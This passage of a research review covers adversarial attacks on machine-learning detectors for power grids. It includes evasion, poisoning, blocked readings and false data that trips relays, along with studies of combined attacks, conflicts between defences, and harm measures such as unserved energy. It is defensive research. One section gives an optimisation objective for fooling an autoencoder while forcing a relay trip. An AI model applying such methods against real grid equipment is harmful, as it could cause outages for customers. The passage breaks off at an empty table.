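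Xu and Teng also tested a replay attack, which replaces current readings with the previous day's. A simpler autoencoder that uses one snapshot at a time caught only 6.3 percent of these attacks, barely more than its false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Blocking a fifth of the readings lowered that to 4.7 percent, a small drop because the detector already missed nearly all the replays. The detector that uses six snapshots caught 84.2 percent of the replays with complete data and 71.1 percent with a fifth of the readings missing. Whether a combined attack is worse than a strong single attack can therefore depend on the detector.

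### Three kinds of electricity theft in one test set

Adding more kinds of attack to a test set is a different exercise. Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin (2022), in *Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, objected that earlier researchers had tested theft detectors against only one kind of attack. They used a year and a half of half-hourly readings from 3,000 smart meters in Ireland and generated three groups of attacks:

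- Simple attacks reduce the reported consumption, report zero for part of the day, or move consumption to cheaper hours.
- Evasion attacks use the detector's gradient to find lower readings that it will accept as honest.
- Poisoning attacks put theft samples into the training data with an honest label.

The three groups made up equal parts of the malicious data. Malicious data made up 15, 25 or 50 percent of the whole data set in separate experiments, so each group contributed 5, about 8 or about 17 percent. The table gives the results for the weakest of the seven detectors, a statistical forecasting model called ARIMA, and the strongest, which joins several neural networks in sequence.

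| Detector | Measure | 15% malicious | 25% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Thefts detected | 71.4% | 63.2% | 52.7% |
| ARIMA | Honest samples flagged | 28.1% | 36.4% | 46.6% |
| Joined networks | Thefts detected | 92.7% | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| Joined networks | Honest samples flagged | 5.5% | 8.1% | 11.2% |

At the highest level, ARIMA did little better than chance. The joined networks lost only about 5 points of detection, although they flagged twice as many honest samples as before.

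These results show how the detectors respond as the amount of attack increases. They cannot show whether the three groups interact, because every level includes all of them in the same proportions. The table could look the same if one group caused the whole decline.

The poisoned samples are the most likely cause. The detection rate is calculated only from thefts and the flagging rate only from honest samples, so adding more malicious samples to the test set should not by itself change either rate. More mislabelled thefts in the training data would change both, because they shift the boundary the detector learns between honest and dishonest readings. The paper does not report separate results for the three groups, so this is an inference.

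In earlier studies that the paper cites, joined networks of this kind achieved 90.1 percent against high levels of evasion alone and 92.2 percent against high levels of poisoning alone, compared with 87.6 percent in the paper's pooled test. The difference of a few points could come from changes in the data or in the amount of attack. A cleaner experiment would keep the malicious share at 50 percent and compare data sets containing only evasion, only poisoning, and an equal mixture. To measure an interaction, the tester would also have to poison the detector and then use evasion against the poisoned version.

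### Poisoning and evasion in image classifiers

*A Tale of Evil Twins*, a study done outside the power sector several years ago, uses four sets of images to compare evasion alone, poisoning alone and an attack that optimises the two together. The outcome measure is the model's average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the wrong answer that the attacker wants.

The researchers also put the evasion and poisoning budgets on a common scale. They measured the evasion budget by the size of the change to the image, and the poisoning budget by how many other images the poisoned model gets wrong. They then divided each by the amount that method needs to succeed alone, so a budget of 0.2 means a fifth of that amount.

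On images for skin cancer screening, evasion with a budget of 0.2 produced a confidence of about 0.25 in the wrong answer, and poisoning with the same budget produced about 0.4. The joint attack, with a budget of 0.2 for each, produced more than 0.8. The gain over poisoning alone is at least 0.4. The interaction is at least 0.15, and it is larger if confidence in the wrong answer was above zero before the attack. But the joint attack used both budgets, while each single attack used only one.

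Another of their experiments answers that objection. On images of traffic signs, the researchers fixed the confidence at 0.9 and varied the mixture. An evasion budget of 0.05 reduced the poisoning budget from 1 to at most 0.52. If the two fractions can be added, the combination needed at most 0.57 in total, little more than half the resources of either method alone. Pan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they fixed the damage and looked for the fewest resources needed to cause it.

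A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each answer. Evasion moves an image across the boundary into the wrong region, while poisoning makes the boundary bulge until it surrounds the image. If evasion moves the image halfway to the boundary, the bulge needs to be only half as high. The volume of the bulge determines how many other images the model gets wrong, and for a shallow bulge that volume shrinks much faster than the height. Halving the height reduces the volume to about a quarter in three dimensions and about a thirty-second in nine. Real images have thousands of dimensions, but real boundaries are less regular than in this simplified picture.

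Grid readings also have many dimensions, so the same reinforcement could occur in a learned detector. But the study assumes that the developer adopts a model the attacker has already trained, which gives the attacker much more control than inserting false readings into a utility's archive would. The altered images also do not have to satisfy physical laws, as grid readings do. Because of these differences, the result is a poor basis for predicting the size of the effect in grid models, though it is a reason to run the experiment on them.

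### Recent grid studies and their missing tests

Research from 2025 and 2026 includes more comparisons of this kind, but no complete four-part test of a learned grid model at an equal total budget appears to exist. Most of the recent experiments leave out at least one necessary run, as did the experiment with the learned attacker on Grid2Op, which mixed methods without testing each one separately.

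The most thorough recent comparison involves no machine learning model. In *GRID-MRI*, Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos (2026) simulated attacks on nine solar plants in a 39-bus grid, with scenarios based on the Polish campaign of December 2025. They ran the grid with no attack, with each plant attacked alone, and with several plants attacked in sequence. To predict the effect of the sequence, they added up the changes in generator speed from the separate attacks, each shifted to the time of that attack in the sequence. They expressed the damage as the equivalent number of seconds of complete failure.

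| Plants disconnected | Generation lost | Loss predicted by adding | Actual loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,115 MW | 1.82 s | 6.77 s | 3.72 |
| 9 | 1,540 MW | 2.31 s | 9.45 s | 4.09 |

No attack on a single plant caused a loss above 0.32 seconds. The interaction factor, which is the difference between the actual and predicted losses divided by the larger of the two, was 0.73 for six plants and 0.76 for nine.

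Both sequences made the grid collapse, although it survived each single attack and should also have survived the sequences according to the sum of the separate effects. Adding up separate effects can therefore badly underestimate the damage when a system is close to a stability limit. The ratio is high partly because the scoring rule counts performance as zero from the moment of collapse. The attack budgets were also very unequal, since the sequences disconnected six or nine plants and each single attack affected one. The study shows an interaction between targets, but it does not show that mixing methods matters. Testing that would require removing the same 1,115 MW by one method and then by a mixture.

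Interaction between targets may also be uncommon. *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization* (2026) measures it for pairs of line outages by dividing their joint effect on line overloads by the sum of their separate effects. A ratio of 1 means the effects simply add. The ratio is generally close to 1 because most pairs of lines have little electrical influence on each other, and only the exceptions need detailed study. In the invented example with the four miss rates, the same calculation gives 43 / 25 = 1.72.

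An attacker can combine some attacks without a larger budget. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) describes an attacker who controls devices such as batteries and heat pumps and alternates between raising demand and feeding in power. Suppose the attacker has idle batteries that can charge or discharge at 500 MW. Charging them causes a shortage of 500 MW, and the grid's reserves respond by adding 500 MW. If the attacker then switches the batteries to discharging, the grid has a surplus of 1,000 MW until the reserves reduce their output. Either action alone would have caused an imbalance of 500 MW. The extra damage comes from the order and timing, because the grid's response to the first step adds to the second.

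*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant recent figures for learned models. Its detector uses 22 physical inputs, such as voltages and currents, and 12 inputs that describe network traffic. It classifies each half-second of data as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack. Without interference, its F1 score averaged over the six classes ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on how the researchers divided the data between training and testing.

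An adaptive attack that altered only the physical inputs reduced the score to 0.67, while an attack that altered both kinds of input reduced it to 0.34. Both attacks could change each input by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, but the second could alter all 34 inputs instead of 22, so it had a larger total budget.

Hoque and colleagues describe these attacks as infeasible on a real grid. The attacker edits the detector's inputs directly, and the data set has no wiring information to show whether the altered values are physically consistent. They therefore ran a separate test on a simulated 14-bus grid, where every false reading was consistent with the linear grid model. A single optimised attack in that test reduced the score of a detector that classified readings as normal or attacked from 0.97 to 0.33. With equal numbers of both classes, a detector that labelled everything normal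 would also score 0.33, so adding a second attack method could not have done much more damage.

The experiment with 34 inputs did not test an attack on the network inputs alone. The two inputs that most influenced the detector's decisions were the number of network packets and their total size. A detector that used only network inputs also scored higher than one that used only physical inputs (0.85 versus 0.77). An attack on the network inputs alone might therefore cause most of the drop to 0.34, in which case combining attacks would add little. If that attack left the score near 0.67, combining attacks would add much more. Hoque and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could run this test.

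## Does a defence that withstands each attack withstand them together?

Engineers have mostly designed defences, and researchers have mostly run tests, with one kind of attack in mind. A utility that expects several kinds can install several defences, but each has usually been tested alone. Experiments on images show that defences that withstand separate attacks often fail against combinations. There is less evidence from power grids, and only some of it involves attacks applied together.

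### Four defences and the attacks they are for

| Defence | What it does | Attack it is built for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adds attacked inputs, with the correct answers, to the training data | Evasion by the kinds of change in the training data |
| Ensemble | Combines the answers of several models | Evasion that exploits the quirks of one model |
| Input filter | Smooths, rounds or compresses the input before it reaches the model | Evasion by small changes |
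| Data cleaning | Removes suspicious samples before training | Poisoning |

Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

min over θ of the average over all (x, y) of [max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

In adversarial training, the inner problem is the evasion attack, and the outer one is ordinary training on the altered inputs. The developer has to repeat the attack as the model changes, because an alteration that fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on attacks against object detectors, notes that researchers generally consider adversarial training the most effective defence against evasion. But most of these researchers train against slight changes to every pixel, which they generally regard as infeasible in the physical world. The nearest equivalent on a grid would be an intruder who slightly changes the reading of every meter.

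Filters can reduce a model's accuracy even when nobody attacks it. Xie, He and Fang (2026) note in *TaFD* that early image filters often did this on unaltered pictures.

### How one defence can undo another

Suppose a control room removes noise by replacing its readings with the nearest set that fits the wiring. In the triangle grid, an attacker adds 12 MW to meter A, so the readings are 62, 80 and 33. The filter changes them to 57, 85 and 28. A residual test would have raised an alarm on the unfiltered readings, but the filtered readings have a residual of zero. A learned detector that receives the filtered readings can't use the mismatch either. The engineer can avoid this by running the residual test before the filter.

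Poisoned data could likewise corrupt adversarial training. Suppose a theft detector uses only a household's daily consumption, and an attacker adds a theft sample of 4 kWh, labelled honest, to the training data. If the developer trains against changes of up to 1 kWh, the detector learns from this one false label that everything from 3 to 5 kWh is honest. Cleaning the data before adding the adversarial samples would prevent this if it catches the mislabelled sample. Cleaning afterwards could also remove the adversarial samples, since they are unusual by design.

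These two examples are hypothetical, but researchers have documented similar conflicts outside the grid. According to *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024), an early defence fails if a later one overrides its changes or removes a weakness that the early one relied on. For instance, adversarial training can suppress a pattern that developers have hidden in a model so that they can later prove it is theirs.

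One rule of thumb is that two defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages, such as before and during training. Duddu and colleagues tested this rule on eight combinations from earlier research and 30 that they tested themselves. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to compatible and incompatible pairs, was 40 and 36 percent respectively, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their own rule, based on the two causes of conflict, scored 90 and 86 percent. They class defences against evasion and poisoning as compatible in principle, because both train the model to disregard outliers. The conflict in the theft example is therefore avoidable, but an engineer would have to check for it.

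### Robustness to one change at the expense of another

A conflict can also arise within a single model. Tramèr and Boneh proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) for a simple problem in which a model answers +1 or −1 using one clear signal and many faint ones.

Suppose the clear signal is +1 or −1 and matches the right answer 95 percent of the time. Each of 100 faint signals averages 0.2 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 1, but together they give the right answer 98 percent of the time. One attacker can shift every signal by 0.4. Another can change the signals by a total of 2, enough to reverse the clear one.

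| Model relies on | No attack | Every signal shifted by 0.4 | Changes that total 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clear signal | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The 100 faint signals | 98% | 2% | 96% |

For attack limits set in this way, Tramèr and Boneh proved that every model has an average error rate of at least 50 percent across the two attacks, so no model does better than one that always gives the same answer. A grid model may face a similar choice between relying on one precise meter, which an intruder could take over, and relying on many rough ones, which a compromised data link could shift slightly.

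The trade-off also appeared in experiments, though less severely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a model trained against slight changes to every pixel classified 71.0 percent of images correctly under that attack. A second model, trained against changes limited by their total size, scored 66.2 percent under its own attack. A third model, trained against whichever of the two attacks caused the larger error on each image, scored 61.1 percent when the attacker could choose either one for each image. That was 5 points below what it could have reached without a trade-off. The first model scored 16.4 percent on the same test.

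A model trained against three attacks on handwritten digits seemed more robust than it was. It had learned to ignore small pixel values, which left gradient-based attacks with no slope to follow, as rounding did in the earlier example. Its accuracy was only about 50 percent against attacks that do not need a gradient.

### Splitting one budget between two methods

A test that lets the attacker choose one method for each image is still a pooled test, although a harsh one. Tramèr and Boneh also tried using both methods on the same image with a shared budget. If the attacker uses 30 percent of the first method's limit, only 70 percent of the second's remains. All the models in the table had trained against both methods, but only separately.

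| Images | Methods | Correct, one method per image | Correct, budget split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Changes to every pixel; rotation and shifting | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Photographs | Changes to every pixel; rotation and shifting | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Photographs | Changes to every pixel; changes limited in total | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Averaging explains the small drop in the last row. If a model's error rises linearly with each change, the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the separate effects. When one method at full strength raises the error by 10 and the other by 8, half of each raises it by 9, which is less than the first method alone. Rotation does not fit this pattern because it moves the picture and so changes which pixels matter.

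By analogy with images, combining two kinds of false value on a grid may add little at an equal budget. Blocking a reading or cutting a line could matter more, because it changes how the system responds to the remaining readings. This extrapolation calls for caution, because Pan and colleagues found that blocking does not help a well-informed attacker at equal effort.

### Up to six changes in sequence

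In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues applied up to six changes to an image, one after another. Their attack optimises the strength of each change and searches for the most damaging order. They also trained models against it. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Changes applied | Ordinary training | Trained on slight pixel changes | Trained on all six changes together |
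|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| The above, rotation and brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| The above and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| The above and slight pixel changes | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

The model trained on slight pixel changes was less accurate than the ordinary model until the attack included such changes. This was partly because adversarial training had lowered its accuracy on unaltered images, but it also lost a larger share of that accuracy under attack. After five changes, it kept 14 percent of its original accuracy, compared with 28 percent for the ordinary model.

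Training on the combination helped a great deal, but the model had already seen every kind of change in the test during training, so the results do not show how well it would handle a new kind. Each change also kept its full range, so the attacker's total budget grew with every row. The decline therefore reflects both the larger budget and the mixture, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's split budget isolates the effect of the mixture.

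The order of the changes also affects a model's score. One of the models trained on the combination, this time on CIFAR-10, scored 32.3 percent when the six changes came in random order and 21.8 percent when the attacker chose the order. A tester who applies the changes in random order will therefore overstate a model's robustness.

Hsiung and colleagues argue that standard tests also rank models wrongly. For ten leading models, the correlation between the standard ranking and the ranking under combined changes was below 0.4. But the rankings under the random-order and chosen-order versions of their own attack correlated even less, at 0.16, so ten models may be too few, or too similar, to rank reliably.

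### Trade-offs in work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods reduce the trade-off without removing it. Xie and colleagues compared their method, TaFD, with two earlier ones on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Method | Correct under slight pixel changes | Correct under colour changes | Average | Most it could score if the attacker chooses |
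|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 14.2% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 17.5% | 4.7% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 25.5% | 13.6% |

TaFD first classifies the attack on an image by the traces it leaves, which are fine-grained for pixel changes and smooth for colour changes. It then sends the image to a part of the network that specialises in that kind of attack. It is the most balanced of the three, but its 13.6 percent is little more than half of what a model trained only against pixel changes achieves. An image altered in both ways would be hard for this design to handle, because the image can go to only one specialised part.

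Papers also use "union" for different scores. *S2O* (2026) uses "union accuracy" for the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every tested attack, while *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of two attack scores. MNG would score 17.5 percent by the second definition but at most 4.7 percent by the first. Neither score includes images altered by two methods at once, so a high "union" score doesn't show how well a model withstands simultaneous attacks.

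Available computing power limits how far a developer can take joint training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that computing every attack at every training step becomes computationally demanding as the list of attacks grows. Some methods therefore pick one attack at random at each step or favour the attacks that the model handles worst.

Adversarial training can also make a model less robust to some natural changes in its data, according to evidence cited in a survey, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025). On a grid, these changes could include a new season or newly connected solar farms. Training can also target natural changes directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an improvement of nearly 25 percent over other methods after training on two natural disturbances at once.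 As with Hsiung and colleagues' model, the developer knew the combination in advance.

### Blocked readings that hide an intrusion

*@PAD* (Ozdagli, Barreto and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested adversarial training on grid data against two attack methods at once. The detector is a small neural network that classifies events on a laboratory transmission system as normal or as attacks. The data appears to come from the laboratory system that Mutua and colleagues used. The intruder trips a breaker, changes a relay's settings or injects false data, then blocks a few readings so that the event looks normal. The blocked readings arrive as zeros. The intruder has complete knowledge of the detector and uses it to calculate which readings to block.

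The researchers then trained a new detector on a mixture of 25 percent original data and 75 percent data with blocked readings.

| Readings blocked | Accuracy, original detector | Accuracy, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 81–83% |
| 1 | 31.1% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 26.1% |
| 6 | 12.8% | 19.5% |

These figures come from new attacks that the researchers calculated for each detector. When they reused the attacks designed for the original detector, the retrained one scored about 80 percent, so a tester who ran only those attacks would have judged the defence a success. The gap probably arose because the developer calculated the attacks only once, before retraining, instead of recalculating them as the model changed. Ozdagli and colleagues left retraining with recalculated attacks for later work.

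Accuracy is a poor measure here because 774 of the 994 test events were attacks, so labelling every event an attack would score 78 percent. The original detector wrongly flagged 113 of the 220 normal events. The number of attacks detected is more informative. It fell from 708 with nothing blocked to 202 with one reading blocked, and retraining raised the 202 only to 266.

Blocking was the only attack used in the adversarial training, and the researchers did not test whether the benefit carried over to an attack left out of training. The blocking attack sets exactly one input to zero, which may also be harder to do than it sounds. Each of the four phasor measurement units supplies 29 of the inputs, so an intruder who cut off a unit would blank all 29, and zeroing only one is closer to falsifying data than to blocking it.

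### Graph-based detectors under evasive false data

A graph-based detector uses the grid's wiring as well as the readings, so it can compare each substation with its neighbours. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks*, tested such detectors on simulated grids of 14, 39 and 118 buses. They used six simple attacks, such as added noise and replayed readings, and six evasive ones, including one-step and iterated gradient attacks. The table gives the share of attacks detected.

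| Detector | Simple false data | Evasive, no inside knowledge | Evasive, full knowledge | Evasive, full knowledge and the most central substations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 84.9% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 62.3% |
| Joined networks | 89.4% | 82.3% | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| Graph network | 94.1% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Graph autoencoder that also tracks changes over time | 97.5% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 95.4% |

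Joined networks of this type did best in the pooled test on electricity theft, but here an attacker with full knowledge got nearly a third of the attacks past them by targeting central substations.

Adversarial training improved detection less than changing the detector did. Under evasive attacks by an attacker with full knowledge, it raised the convolutional network's detection rate from 72.5 to 76.6 percent and the graph network's from 90.7 to 91.9 percent. Replacing the convolutional network with the graph network raised the rate by 18 percentage points without adversarial training. The adversarial training used evasive samples, and the paper gives no separate result for a kind of evasion not included in them.

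The graph autoencoder trained only on normal readings, so it saw no attacks during training. But Takiddin and colleagues chose the detectors' settings by their detection rate on validation data, which requires examples of attacks. Another sign that the attacks influenced the tuning is that the false-alarm rate rose from 1.9 percent under simple attacks to 4.0 percent under the strongest evasive ones. A fixed detector with a fixed threshold would flag the same normal readings whatever the attacker did to the others.

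Half of the pooled test samples were normal, and the rest came from the 12 attacks in varying proportions, with one attack per sample. The evasive samples also started from normal readings, not from false data that an attacker wanted to disguise. The high scores are therefore encouraging for separate attacks, but they are weak evidence that the detector would catch an intruder who has to mislead both it and state estimation at the same time.

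### Layers that fail in different ways

Supporters of layered defence reply that a utility doesn't have to depend on one model and can run several checks that use different evidence, so that an attack that gets past one sets off another. In the triangle, blocking meter C hides a false value on meter A from the residual test, but a simple rule that flags silent meters would still raise an alarm, which helps only as long as operators take it seriously.

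A defence against one attack in a combination can also help against the combined attack, as training with random gaps did in Xu and Teng's experiment.

A second layer of defence adds less when it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If each layer misses 10 percent of attacks, 1 percent get past both when the failures are independent, but 10 percent do when both layers always miss the same attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found that, for most images, a model withstood either every attack or none. Their result concerns one model under several attacks, not several layers, but it suggests that some inputs may be difficult for every defence.

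How the system combines the layers' outputs also matters. Tramèr and Boneh note that an ensemble of two models, each robust to a different attack, may resist neither. Suppose two detectors each estimate the probability of an attack, and the system raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. If one detector correctly gives 0.8 but the attacker has pushed the other down to 0.1, the average is 0.45 and the system raises no alarm. Raising an alarm when either detector exceeds 0.5 would catch this attack but increase false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 5 percent of normal readings could together flag up to 10 percent.

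To test whether two layers of defence fail independently, an engineer would run the same attacks against each layer alone and then against both, keeping the overall false-alarm rate the same each time. Suppose each layer misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. If about 10 get past both, the failures look unrelated. If 80 do, the second layer adds little. The engineer would then give an adaptive attacker the same budget and full knowledge of both layers. If the number that get past both rises from 10 to 60, the layers only seemed independent because the earlier attacks did not target their shared weakness.

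The tester should repeat this for each attack method alone and for the combination, because layers that fail independently under single attacks may fail together when one blocked meter supplies both. Switching off one layer at a time would expose conflicts between layers. For example, if detection improves without the input filter, the filter is removing evidence that another layer needs.

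## Does a wrong model output harm the grid?

Most tests described so far count a model's mistakes, such as missed attacks and false alarms. But a mistake can cause a blackout or have no effect on the grid, depending on whether an operator, a relay or spare capacity prevents the harm. To find out how dangerous a combined attack is, a tester has to trace how the model's error affects the grid.

### From a missed attack to a blackout, or to nothing

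Forecasts and switching recommendations usually go to an operator, who can reject them. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, quotes Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), who warns that AI can recommend actions "that human experts would know not to take". An expert can catch such an error, but an attacker can aim for plausible errors that are harder to notice. If the attacker has also falsified the readings on the operator's screen, the operator will check the bad recommendation against the same false data and may see no reason to object.

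Other outputs take effect without review. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) covers models that respond to an attack by disconnecting some customers, and cites an earlier scheme that did this without an operator. A false alarm from such a model could be enough to cause an outage.

Protection relays are the next barrier. A relay measures current or voltage at its own location and opens a breaker when the reading passes a limit. It normally takes no input from a forecasting or switching model, so it can stop a bad decision from burning out a transformer. But relays protect equipment rather than customers, and opening a breaker can cut off supply or push power onto other lines.

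The effect of a wrong output depends on the spare capacity of the lines and generators. In the triangle grid, substation 1 supplies 130 MW to the other two. If a false reading gets past a detector and a relay opens the line from 1 to 3, all 130 MW must flow through the line from 1 to 2, which carried 50 MW before. The line from 2 to 3 can carry 150 MW.

| Capacity of line 1–2 | Response | Overload | Energy not supplied |
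|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | None needed | None | 0 |
| 100 MW | After ten minutes, a spare generator at substation 3 supplies 30 MW | 30 MW for ten minutes | 0 |
| 100 MW | After ten minutes, the operator disconnects 30 MW of demand for two hours | 30 MW for ten minutes | 60 MWh |
| 100 MW | None, so after ten minutes a relay opens the line and both substations lose power for two hours | 30 MW for ten minutes | 260 MWh |

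The detector made the same mistake in every row.

Spare capacity also lets combined attacks reinforce each other in a way that a detector's score does not measure. If every line can carry 150 MW, losing either line from substation 1 does no harm, because the other can carry all 130 MW. Losing both cuts off substations 2 and 3, and a two-hour outage leaves 260 MWh unsupplied. The detector might miss each false reading equally often whether the attacks occur alone or together, so its miss rate would show no interaction.

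### Energy, overloads, voltage and recovery

Detection accuracy gives every missed attack the same weight. Missing ten attacks that each interrupt 1 MWh of supply to customers does less harm than missing two that each interrupt 100 MWh, but it lowers accuracy more. Accuracy also usually ignores timing. A relay can open a breaker in a fraction of a second, so an alarm one second later may count as a success even though the line is already disconnected.

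Researchers still rely on such scores. *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026) compares detectors by accuracy, precision, recall and similar measures, none of which depends on whether a breaker opened. Four other measures come closer to harm:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unserved energy | The demand that the grid failed to supply, added up over time, in MWh |
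| Overload duration | The time each line or transformer spends above its limit, reported with the size of the overload |
| Voltage violations | The number of times the voltage is outside its permitted range, reported with the size and length of each deviation |
| Time to recovery | The time from the start of the attack until all customers have power and all readings stay within normal limits |

With D for demand, S for supply and Δt for the length of a time step, unserved energy is

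E = Σ (Dₜ − Sₜ) × Δt

The tester should run the test with and without the attack, under the same demand, weather and equipment faults, and report the difference. Otherwise the tester would blame the attack for an outage that a storm would have caused anyway. The run without an attack also shows how the detector's false alarms affect the grid.

The size of a voltage deviation matters because a simple count can hide it. Chung and Zhang, in their test of learned voltage control, counted a violation at each time step when voltages were more than 5 percent from normal. A deviation of 6 percent therefore counts as much as one of 20 percent. For a voltage v on a scale where normal is 1, this sum includes both size and length:

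Σ max(0, |vₜ − 1| − 0.05) × Δt

A tester should report the four measures separately, because improving one can worsen another. For example, an operator might accept ten minutes of overload to avoid disconnecting anyone. Survival time in Grid2Op, the simulator used for switching agents, records the blackout but omits most of these differences.

### From stored data to a full-scale grid

| Test | What it includes | What it can miss |
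|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The model and stored data | Everything the model's output would have changed, including its own later inputs |
| Closed-loop simulation | The model and a simulated grid that responds to it | Device timing, network delays, and any physics that the equations leave out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Some real devices, connected to a grid simulated in real time | Faults in the parts that remain simulated |
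| Full-scale test grid | Real lines and equipment at working voltage | Effects that need a much larger grid, real customers or conditions too dangerous to create |

An offline test of the false reading in the triangle would record only a missed attack. A closed-loop simulation would also show the overload on the line from 1 to 2. Connecting a real relay would let the tester see whether the breaker opens before the detector's alarm arrives.

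"Hardware-in-the-loop" tests vary widely in how much hardware they include. *ROAM*, the study of moving target defence, ran its learned defence on a 118-bus testbed with 18 virtual phasor measurement units and one physical unit. The testbed added live network traffic and the irregular timing of real devices and operating systems, which the training simulation lacked. But this setup could have missed a fault that appears only when many physical units run together.

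*Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (2026) describes a test bench with more real protection equipment. An amplifier produces the currents and voltages of a line in a 9-bus grid, and the relay sends its trip signal back to the amplifier. The bench can show whether and when false data trips a real relay. However, by a strict definition the loop is only partly closed, because a simulation calculated the currents and voltages in advance. The bench therefore cannot show how power would shift to other lines after the trip.

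None of the four kinds of test includes an operator by default. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) plans to test AI tools for operators in its Electricity Infrastructure Operating Center, in a project with Amazon Web Services. One aim is to sort information without overwhelming the people who must act on it. To measure how well operators catch a model's errors, such a test would need to give them wrong recommendations, some supported by false readings, and record how many they accept.

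### False currents that trip a relay

If an attacker falsifies a relay's input, the relay no longer blocks the attack but carries it out. *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) studies overcurrent relays, which disconnect a line when its current is too high. The paper's test system connects a power plant to the rest of the grid through three substations and four lines.

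The researchers began with two simple attacks. One changed the settings of a current sensor, and the other sent falsely high current readings over the substation's network. In a simulation of both the grid and its communications, each attack disconnected a line when there was no detector.

They then added an autoencoder that examines 240 current readings at a time. It has to accept the high currents of a genuine fault, or it would raise an alarm whenever the relay correctly responded to one. It detected all the simple attacks and raised no false alarms.

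Next, they assumed an attacker who knows the detector's design and parameters. This attacker starts with readings from a simulated fault and adjusts them to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖g(f(x)) − x‖² + max(0, θ − max(x))

Here x is the list of false currents, f compresses it and g reconstructs it. The first term is the reconstruction error, which sets off the alarm when it is too large. The second is a penalty that falls to zero once the highest current reaches θ, a value at or above the relay's limit. If θ is 1,000 amperes, a peak of 900 adds a penalty of 100, and a peak of 1,050 adds none. The attacker therefore cannot fool the detector by making the false current too weak to trip the relay.

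The attack evaded the detector 100 percent of the time. The attacker did not need recordings from the target, because the starting fault came from a simulation of a much smaller generator on a different network. But the same method failed when the researchers started instead with normal readings from the target and scaled them up.

The 100 percent figure measures evasion, not harm to the grid. Khaw and colleagues report disconnected lines only for the two simple attacks, which they tested without the detector. The penalty term makes a trip likely in the evasive attack too, but they do not report how power shifted afterwards or whether any customers lost supply. They note that a real attacker would have to get past any network traffic monitoring, which the evasion experiment does not include.

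### False data in three control loops

Frequency and voltage controllers act within seconds, so operators cannot review each decision. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) models three kinds of control together. Generation control adjusts power plants to keep the frequency at 60 Hz. Voltage regulators control the voltage at each generator. Wide-area control compares generator speeds in different regions and damps slow swings between them.

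The controllers themselves are conventional, and the learned models are the detectors that check their measurements. The attacker knows the control rules and the detector's limits, and plans a series of false measurements that stays within those limits. In the study, relays act if the frequency moves more than 0.5 Hz from normal. On a simulated 39-bus grid with 6,150 MW of demand, the time to reach that point fell as the attacker gained access to more controls:

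| Controls that receive false data | Time to a deviation of 0.5 Hz |
|---|---|
| Generation control | More than 13.3 seconds |
| Generation control and voltage regulators | About 8.3 seconds |
| Generation control, voltage regulators and wide-area control | Less than 6.3 seconds |

These attacks apply one method to several targets, not a mixture of methods. The attacker can also falsify more measurements with each row, and the study reports no comparable time for wide-area control alone. The table therefore shows that wider access is more dangerous, but not whether the targets interact.

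Some attacks left the frequency far from the relay limit. When the attacker falsified the inputs to generation control for only four one-second cycles, the frequency moved by up to 0.15 Hz and the grid then recovered. A continuous attack moved it by up to 0.25 Hz within eight cycles. A detector would lose as many points for missing the short attack as for missing one that tripped a relay.

The researchers also compared a fixed detection rule with four learned detectors, each set to flag 2 percent of normal data. All of them limit how much a reading may change from one control cycle to the next. The table gives the limit on frequency during a sudden 800 MW rise in demand. "Total deviation" is the sum of the frequency and voltage deviations over the simulation. Without an attack, it was 242 on the 39-bus grid and 290 on the 118-bus grid.

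| Grid | Detector | Largest frequency change accepted | Total deviation | Time until frequency reached 60.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
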